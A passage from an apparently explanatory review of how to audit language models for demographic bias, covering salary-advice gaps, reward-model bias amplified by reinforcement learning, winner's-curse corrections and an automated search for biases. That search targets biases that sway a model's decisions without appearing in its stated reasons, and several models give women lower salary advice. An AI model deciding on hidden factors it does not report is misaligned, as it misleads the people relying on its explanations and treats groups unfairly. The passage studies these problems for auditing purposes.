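That average depends heavily on Claude. Because each model supplied the same number of responses, the average for the other three is about $2,500. Born and colleagues emphasize the direction of the gap more than the average. The 95% interval of $5,547 to $6,092 is narrow because there were so many responses, but repeated answers about a few occupations are weak evidence of how much the gap would vary across other jobs.

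Three of these models also appear in Gao and colleagues' hiring audit, where GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no gender gap and Llama 3.3 70B favoured women. Yet all three suggested lower salaries for women. One possible reason, which neither study tests, is that the models have learned from real pay data, in which women earn less, while their developers have worked harder on reducing bias in hiring decisions.

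Born and colleagues also had the models rank 25 things a candidate might negotiate. Remote work and parental leave tended to rank higher for women, while company shares and relocation help ranked higher for men. Only wellness programmes showed no significant difference. The researchers then asked 500 US adults how strongly they associated each item with a breadwinner or a caregiver. The more people associated an item with caregiving, the more the models tended to favour it for women (absolute rank correlation 0.71).

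This second difference is less clearly unfair than the salary difference. Women may on average care more about flexible hours, and advice that reflects this could suit many users. But Born and colleagues argue that the prompts contained nothing about family or preferences, so the models applied a group average to a person who had shown no sign of fitting it. Users also can't see what the model would have told someone else. The study did not measure whether people follow the advice.

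### Reinforcement learning can widen the gap

The audits compare finished models, so they can't show which stage of training produced a preference. Demir and colleagues measured one stage. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 10,000 conversations that never mention a person. The resulting model treated demographic groups alike but was not very helpful. They then trained it with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers, a second model (the reward model) scored them for quality, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

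Helpfulness improved, but the model's answers differed more between demographic versions of a prompt. After 1,000 steps, the model trained in this ordinary way had the largest gap of any model version tested on Tamkin and colleagues' yes/no decisions. Its open-ended answers also lost points on all four of the judges' criteria, including substance and tone. Training could have widened the log-odds gap just by making all the model's answers more extreme, but that would not explain why its open-ended answers got worse.

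Demir and colleagues traced part of the problem to the reward model. When they gave it identical answers and changed only the person described in the prompt, it scored the answer higher for the white person in 69% of comparisons and for the man in 74%. This general preference has no effect on GRPO, which only compares answers to the same prompt. The harm comes from a second preference, for answers that were written for someone of the same race as the person in the prompt. Answers that the language model had written for a white person scored 0.33 points higher when the prompt described a white person rather than a Black person, while answers written for a Black person scored only 0.15 points higher. Half the difference, about 0.09 points, is a bonus for matching the answer to the person's race. The bonus for gender was about 0.15. Reinforcement learning therefore trains the model to write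 differently for different groups.

The most successful of their remedies was a paired reward. Take a prompt x about a woman and its counterpart x′ about a man. The method swaps the gendered words in the answers to x′, so that they also refer to a woman, and scores both sets of answers under x. It does the same in the other direction under x′, and penalises

½(average score of answers to x − average score of swapped answers to x′)²

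plus the matching term for x′. Scoring both sets under one prompt cancels the reward model's general preference for that prompt. The penalty also leaves harmless differences in wording alone. A stricter method, which pushed the model towards the same next-word probabilities for both people, did not prevent the answers from drifting apart. One model trained that way told a white user that race has no bearing on saving money, and sent a Black user to Black-led financial organisations.

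The paired reward gave the highest scores for open-ended answers, and the answers were about as helpful as with ordinary training. The gap on yes/no decisions still grew, but more slowly. When the researchers also included questions whose answers should depend on the person's group, the gap ended as large as with ordinary training, and the model gave fewer correct answers to test questions that call for different treatment.

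These results concern one model with 4 billion parameters and one reward model, and a different reward model might have a smaller bonus or none. The three language models that judged the open-ended answers agreed rather weakly after correcting for chance, although averaging over many answers reduces that noise. The experiment still shows that the choice of test matters. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, the ordinarily trained model had less bias than the model it started from, while its open-ended answers got worse on every criterion.

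## How can one search for hidden bias and still report a trustworthy estimate?

An auditor looking for hidden bias usually has to try many term pairs, prompts and contexts, because the model may react to identity in only a few of them. As the number of tries grows, chance accounts for more of the largest result (the winner's curse). Statisticians have several remedies, but each one uses up data, reduces sensitivity or requires an extra assumption.

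In the earlier example of 50 term pairs, noise accounts for half the variance of the estimates, and the standard error is 0.02. The largest estimate is about 0.07, but that pair's true gap is only about 0.035 on average. The largest true gap among the 50 is about 0.05, and it often belongs to a different pair.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate the errors in such a result. The estimate is 0.035 above the chosen pair's true gap and 0.02 above the largest true gap of any pair. The chosen pair's true gap is therefore 0.015 below the largest, a loss they call regret. An auditor who publishes a figure for one pair needs that figure to be accurate, while a developer deciding which bias to fix first mainly needs to pick the right pair. A method that helps with one aim can do badly on the other.

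### Choose on one half, estimate on the other

The simplest remedy is sample splitting. The auditor divides the sentences in half, finds the pair with the largest gap in the first half, and estimates that pair's gap from the second half alone. The second half had no influence on the choice of pair, so its estimate is correct on average.

With half the sentences, the standard error rises from 0.02 to 0.028. The auditor also chooses less well, so the chosen pair's true gap falls from about 0.035 to 0.029 on average. A typical result is 0.029 with a margin of error of 0.055, which does not exclude zero. In a simulation in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) also found that splitting picked noticeably worse candidates than searching all the data.

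Collecting new sentences can avoid most of this loss. After searching all 50 pairs, the auditor needs new data for only one. Testing that pair on four times as many sentences as it had in the search would reduce the standard error to 0.01 and add only 8% to the total number of sentences.

In a neighbourhood test, the auditor has to split the data by seed sentence. Suppose each pair has ten seeds with 1,000 neighbours each, the model has no real bias, and the standard error of 0.02 comes almost entirely from differences between seeds. If the auditor divides the neighbours at random, every seed has about 500 neighbours in each half. The pair with the largest average gap in the first half will have a gap of about 0.05. Its gap will be almost the same in the second half because both halves come from the same ten seeds, so a false discovery will seem to have passed an independent check.

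If the auditor instead puts five whole seeds in each half, the winning pair's mean gap will be about 0.07 in the first half and, on average, zero in the second. A sentence can also be a seed for two pairs. "He forgets his lines" works for both "he/she" and "his/her", so it should go into the same half for both. In a hiring test, all versions of a CV should stay in the same half.

Cross-fitting uses the data more fully. The auditor chooses a pair on the first half and estimates its gap on the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. However, the two halves may lead to different pairs, and if no pair had a real bias, they would lead to the same one only about one time in 50. When the pairs differ, the average describes how large a gap the search tends to find, not the gap for any particular pair.

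Berman and colleagues compared such corrections in simulated experiments with two treatments. Cross-fitting removed the bias best when the treatments had similar effects. When one treatment was far better, the uncorrected estimate did best, since luck had little influence on which one was selected. To pick the better treatment, they recommend using all the data without correction. An auditor rarely knows in advance how much the true gaps differ, which is a good reason to prefer fresh data where available.

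### Raise the threshold

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of comparisons. With 50 pairs, the auditor tests each at 0.05/50 = 0.001, which again puts the cutoff at about 0.066. The chance of even one false alarm is then at most 5%, however the pairs are related. But a pair with a true gap of 0.05 will cross the cutoff only about one time in five. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gap would have to be about 0.083.

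The same figure gives valid intervals. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) explain in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that if 50 intervals simultaneously contain their true values at least 95% of the time, the auditor can pick any one of them, for any reason, and still rely on it. If the largest estimate were 0.07, its interval would run from 0.004 to 0.136.

Zrnic and Fithian's zoom correction gives a narrower interval when few other pairs came close to being selected. If the selected pair's estimate is far above the rest, its interval is almost the same as an ordinary one.

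Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary when pairs overlap, as "he/she" and "his/her" do. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses a bootstrap to calculate limits that hold for many groups at once. An auditor can use these limits to flag groups that a model serves badly and to certify groups that it serves adequately.

Sometimes the auditor only wants a shortlist and can accept a few false alarms. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) combines its tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. For 50 pairs, the auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.001, the second with 0.002, and so on. The auditor then finds the last p-value below its limit and flags that pair and every pair ranked before it. If ten pairs have p-values below 0.01,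 for example, all ten are flagged, even though a p-value of 0.01 corresponds to a gap of only 0.052. The estimated gaps for flagged pairs still tend to be too large.

### Shrink the estimates towards their mean

Shrinkage corrects the estimates themselves. If s is the standard error and v is the standard deviation of the true gaps, the corrected estimate is

w × estimate + (1 − w) × common mean, where w = v²/(v² + s²).

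Here v and s are both 0.02, so w is 0.5 and the estimate of 0.07 becomes 0.035, with a 95% interval from 0.007 to 0.063. The auditor does not know v, but can estimate v² by subtracting s² from the variance of the 50 estimates. If the estimates vary no more than expected from noise alone, w is zero and every estimate becomes the common mean.

In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on 167 experiments that Meta had run twice. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error from 1.280 to 1.121 thousandths. A version with a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment reduced it to 1.012, 21% less than the uncorrected error. The uncorrected 90% intervals already had about the right coverage, so the improvement was in the point estimates.

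The method relies on the candidates being broadly similar. If 49 pairs have almost no bias and one has a true gap of 0.20, shrinkage with w at 0.5 would cut that gap to 0.10 and understate the one serious problem. The separate factors reduce this risk by shrinking unusual results less. It also makes little sense to shrink gaps for gender and religion towards one mean if the model may treat them quite differently.

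Mudd and colleagues point out that shrinkage can correct for selection among many different effects if the assumed distribution of effects is about right, but it does not correct for selection among repeated tests of the same effect. If an auditor tests "he/she" twenty times and reports only the significant results, the calculation also has to account for the unreported tests.

### Condition on the result of the search

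A conditional interval adjusts for the auditor having chosen to report this pair because its estimate was the largest. Suppose that estimate is 0.070 and the runner-up is 0.030. The auditor would not have reported the first pair if its estimate had been below 0.030, so the calculation uses a normal distribution cut off below that value. The 95% interval is then 0.023 to 0.109, only slightly wider than the ordinary interval of 0.031 to 0.109.

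But if the runner-up is at 0.068, the same calculation gives an interval from −0.67 to 0.09. A winner that barely passes the cutoff could easily have won by luck and have a much lower true gap. Zrnic and Fithian cite a proof that the expected length of such intervals is infinite.

Bakshi and colleagues shorten the intervals by adding some randomness to the selection, so the second-best candidate is sometimes chosen. In one of their simulations, the standard conditional intervals were almost six times as long as theirs. The auditor decides in advance how much selection quality to give up.

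Their intervals also hold for each particular winner, whereas the zoom correction holds only on average over all the pairs that might have won. In the same simulation, its coverage fell short for the particular winner. The difference matters if the report chose to make a claim about "actor/actress" because that pair came first.

Here is how the remedies treat a largest estimate of 0.07 in the example:

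| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.070 | 0.031 to 0.109 |
| Bonferroni | 0.070 | 0.004 to 0.136 |
| Shrinkage | 0.035 | 0.007 to 0.063 |
| Conditional, runner-up at 0.030 | not given | 0.023 to 0.109 |
| Conditional, runner-up at 0.068 | not given | −0.67 to 0.09 |
| Split in half (typical result) | 0.029 | −0.026 to 0.084 |

Shrinkage seems clearly better in the example, but the example satisfies exactly the assumptions it needs. Estimating bias on fresh data requires fewer assumptions, and readers can understand it without knowing this theory.

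### An automated search on seven models

Arcuschin and colleagues used several of these safeguards in a search for biases that change a model's decision but don't appear among the reasons it gives. They tested seven models from 2025 on 1,336 CVs, 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications.

For each task, the search works as follows:

1. A program sorts the inputs into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each. From these 30 inputs, OpenAI's o3 proposes concepts that might affect a decision, such as gender, Spanish fluency or a formal tone.
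2. A smaller model writes two versions of each input, one with more of the concept and one with less or the opposite.
3. Another model checks up to 100 pairs of versions per concept. The concept stays only if at least 75% of the pairs change little else.
4. The model under test judges both versions, starting with about 200 inputs and adding more in stages. The final results for each concept rest on 766 to 2,500 inputs.
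5. The program drops any concept that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of its original answers, or in more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

o3 has no access to the tested model's decisions, so it cannot favour concepts that happened to produce large gaps. This matters more than keeping the 30 inputs separate from the rest, because the auditor could reuse those inputs in the test without introducing the winner's curse.

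Arcuschin and colleagues test whether a concept has an effect with McNemar's test, which uses only the inputs where the decision changed. Suppose a model accepts 70 of the 1,336 CVs only in the woman's version and 37 only in the man's. The difference is 33 CVs, or 2.5 percentage points. The decision changed for 107 CVs in total, and dividing 33 by the square root of 107 gives 3.19 standard errors, or a p-value of 0.0014. This would be convincing in a single test. But with 80 concepts, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.0006, or about 3.42 standard errors, so the program would not report the difference.

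The program also checks the results before all the inputs are complete. After a fraction t of the inputs, it divides the required number of standard errors by √t, so the example would require 6.8 standard errors after a quarter of the inputs and 4.8 after half. It drops any concept whose chance of reaching significance has fallen below 1%. These rules cut the cost by about a third, to $5,043.

### What the search found

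The search reported 52 biases, with effects between 1.5 and 6.0 percentage points. In the six models for which the paper breaks down the directions, all 22 gender effects favoured women and all 21 effects of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. The sign of an effect depends on how the concept is labelled, so −5.0 points for "Favors Male" in Gemma 3 27B and +2.9 for "Favors Female" in GPT-4.1 both mean that the model favoured the woman.

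These 43 effects are not all independent. For example, four are gender effects in hiring for Claude Sonnet 4, found by changing the gender on the same set of CVs in different ways. The agreement across tasks and model families is better evidence of a general tendency than the number of effects.

The search also found effects that a tester with a fixed list of groups might have missed. Both Gemma models approved more loans when the application was written in better English or a more formal tone. Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 points higher for applicants who belonged to a minority religion.

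The number of reported biases is a poor measure of how biased a model is, because the search leaves out biases the model mentions in its answers. In one hiring test, better English raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 points, far more than any reported bias, but it was left out because the model cited it in 79% of its answers. Grok 4.1 Fast had only three reported biases, partly because it discusses applicants' backgrounds more freely than the other models. In one check on university admissions, it cited race in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

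To check that the search works, the researchers gave Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour or reject certain applicants. The search found 34 of these 40 biases and identified the direction correctly each time. But the instructions were to "always" approve or reject these people, so the test gives little indication of how likely the search is to find a 3-point bias. All five complete runs with Gemma 3 12B found a gender bias, but only two found a preference for ethnic minorities. A single run that misses a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept doesn't affect the model's decisions.

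### Do a third of the biases include zero?

Arcuschin and colleagues report that only 35 of the 52 biases (67%) have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero. This is a less serious weakness than it looks, because the intervals are the wrong kind for the experiment. They come from the Agresti–Caffo method, which *Confidence intervals for Paired Proportions in SAS*, a PSI AIMS guide for statisticians, describes as a method for independent proportions. The proportions in this experiment are paired because the model judged two versions of the same application, so most of the variation between applicants cancels out.

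For paired decisions, the guide gives the standard error as

(1/N) × √(a + b − (a − b)²/N),

where N is the number of pairs, and a and b are the numbers of decisions that changed in each direction. Hirji and Fagerland (2011), in *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data*, show that the p-value is enough to recover an approximate interval when a paper does not report these counts.

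QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers by 4.0 points across 1,175 CVs, with a p-value of about 0.0000006. That p-value puts the effect about 5 standard errors from zero, so one standard error is 0.8 points. It also implies that about 68 decisions changed in favour of Spanish speakers and 21 against them. The resulting paired interval is 2.4 to 5.6 points, narrower than the published interval of 0.3 to 7.7.

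The same reasoning applies to all 52 biases. To pass the Bonferroni correction, each estimate had to be at least about 3.2 standard errors from zero. A 95% interval extends only 1.96 standard errors from the estimate, so every correctly computed interval would exclude zero.

A milder form of this problem occurs in medical statistics. *Comparing paired vs non-paired statistical methods of analyses* simulates studies that match treated patients with similar untreated ones. A test for independent groups should give false alarms 5% of the time, but its rate was below 4% in 14 of 20 scenarios. The rate for McNemar's test, which accounts for the pairing, never fell below 4%. Ignoring the pairing matters more with CVs, because two versions of one CV are much more alike than two matched patients.

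### Are the effects too large?

The paired intervals do not correct the estimates for selection. Suppose 8% of decisions change when the concept changes, and the auditor tests 80 concepts on 1,336 CVs. An estimated effect has to reach about 2.7 points to qualify at the end of the test, or 5.3 points to stop the test halfway. If the true effect is 4 points and the test stops halfway, the reported effect is at least 1.3 points too high. Even without early stopping, a true effect of 2 points would be reported only if chance raised the estimate to 2.7 or more.

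Arcuschin and colleagues ran one experiment without early stopping. They took nine hiring concepts, had the language model write three new sets of CV versions for each, and tested Gemma 3 12B on all the CVs. Four of the concepts were among the reported biases, with an average effect of 4.0 points in QwQ-32B. In the new test, those four averaged 1.6 points and the other five averaged 2.0 points.

Selection would explain the fall from 4.0 to 1.6, but so might a real difference between QwQ and Gemma. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to retest each reported bias on the same model with new applications. This would probably take little compute, since only 52 biases were reported from 2,247 combinations of model and concept. Two of the three tasks already use invented applications, so new ones are easy to make.

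### A language model wrote both versions

A language model that adds or removes one feature can easily change others. When it shortened CVs, it removed achievements along with words, so a preference for the longer versions could be reasonable. The quality check detected this problem and removed 235 of 556 concepts in total. However, when one of the researchers independently rated 75 pairs, the checking model's ratings were within one point of the researcher's on a five-point scale for only 80% of them.

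Some flawed pairs did get through. In the paper's example of a bias towards formal language, the casual applicant wants a loan to "just relax and have some great times" on holiday, while the formal applicant wants a "much-needed" holiday for "my family and me". The versions differ in tone, but only the formal one mentions a family and a need for rest, and a loan officer might respond to either of those details.

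The size of the effect varied with how the new CV versions were written. For one gender concept, it was 2.0 points with the first two sets of versions and 0.2 with the third. Across the nine concepts, the direction of the effect never changed between the three sets, but the standard deviation between them averaged 0.64 points, which is sizeable when the effects are only about 2 points.

### Would a neighbourhood improve the estimate?

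The 2021 neighbourhood experiment raises a similar question about generated text. Zhang and colleagues say their method can make an evaluation more robust when the test set is small, but they filtered the seeds by the size of the gap. A fairer test would use random seeds and compare the results with a reliable answer.

A researcher could collect 2,000 real sentences containing "actor" and set aside 1,500 of them. The average gap on these 1,500 is the benchmark. From the other 500, the researcher draws five seeds at random and calculates the average gap for the seeds alone (k = 0) and for their neighbourhoods at k = 3. The researcher records how far each average is from the benchmark and repeats the process a thousand times. If the k = 3 averages are usually closer, the neighbourhoods improve the estimate.

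The answer probably depends on the number of seeds. Averaging over neighbours removes some of the luck in the exact wording of each seed, but generated sentences may also have a different average gap from real ones. Suppose gaps have a standard deviation of 0.10 and neighbours of the same seed have a correlation of 0.5. The typical errors would then be:

| Random seeds | Seeds only | Neighbourhoods, same average gap as real text | Neighbourhoods, average gap off by 0.02 |
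|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.050 | 0.054 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.037 |
| 50 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.022 |

With two or five seeds, neighbourhoods improve the estimate even if the generated sentences are somewhat unrepresentative, but with 50 seeds the same flaw makes the neighbourhood estimate worse than the plain average. Adding more neighbours cannot fix this, so the researcher should repeat the test with different numbers of seeds, several classifiers and several term pairs.

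Nobody seems to have published this test. The closest work concerns accuracy rather than counterfactual gaps. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) trained a generator to produce extra test data for minority groups. This gave better estimates of a model's performance on those groups than the real test data alone.

*Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) had less success when it measured error directly on generated data. With a real test set of 500 examples from census data, this estimate was sometimes above the true error and sometimes below it. The paper's own method, which optimises the generated set, gave more reliable limits on the true error. Generated data can therefore help, but these results do not show whether a general-purpose masked model that replaces three words in a film review would help too.

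### A procedure for an auditor

1. Decide which texts the audit should represent, which output to measure, and how small a gap would still matter. Fix the sign so that a positive gap always favours the same group.
2. Collect original texts without looking at the model's gaps. Divide them at random into a search set and a confirmation set, and keep every version and neighbour of a text in the same set.
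3. Search freely in the first set, using neighbourhoods, different prompts and concepts proposed by a language model. Keep a record of everything tried, including whatever shows no effect.
4. Choose a few candidates, perhaps five, and write down the expected direction and the exact calculation for each. Have a person read a sample of the altered texts.
5. Run only these candidates on the confirmation set, together with matched paraphrases or other harmless edits. Calculate the uncertainty by original text and correct for the number of candidates. With five, each needs about 2.6 standard errors.
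6. If there are too few originals to divide, use them all for the search. Report shrunken estimates next to Bonferroni intervals, and describe the results as provisional.
7. Publish the confirmed gaps with their intervals, the number of original texts, the number of candidates tried, and the smallest gap the test could reliably have detected.
8. After the developer changes the model, collect new originals for the next confirmation set. Otherwise, the changes may fit the old sentences and leave the bias in place elsewhere.
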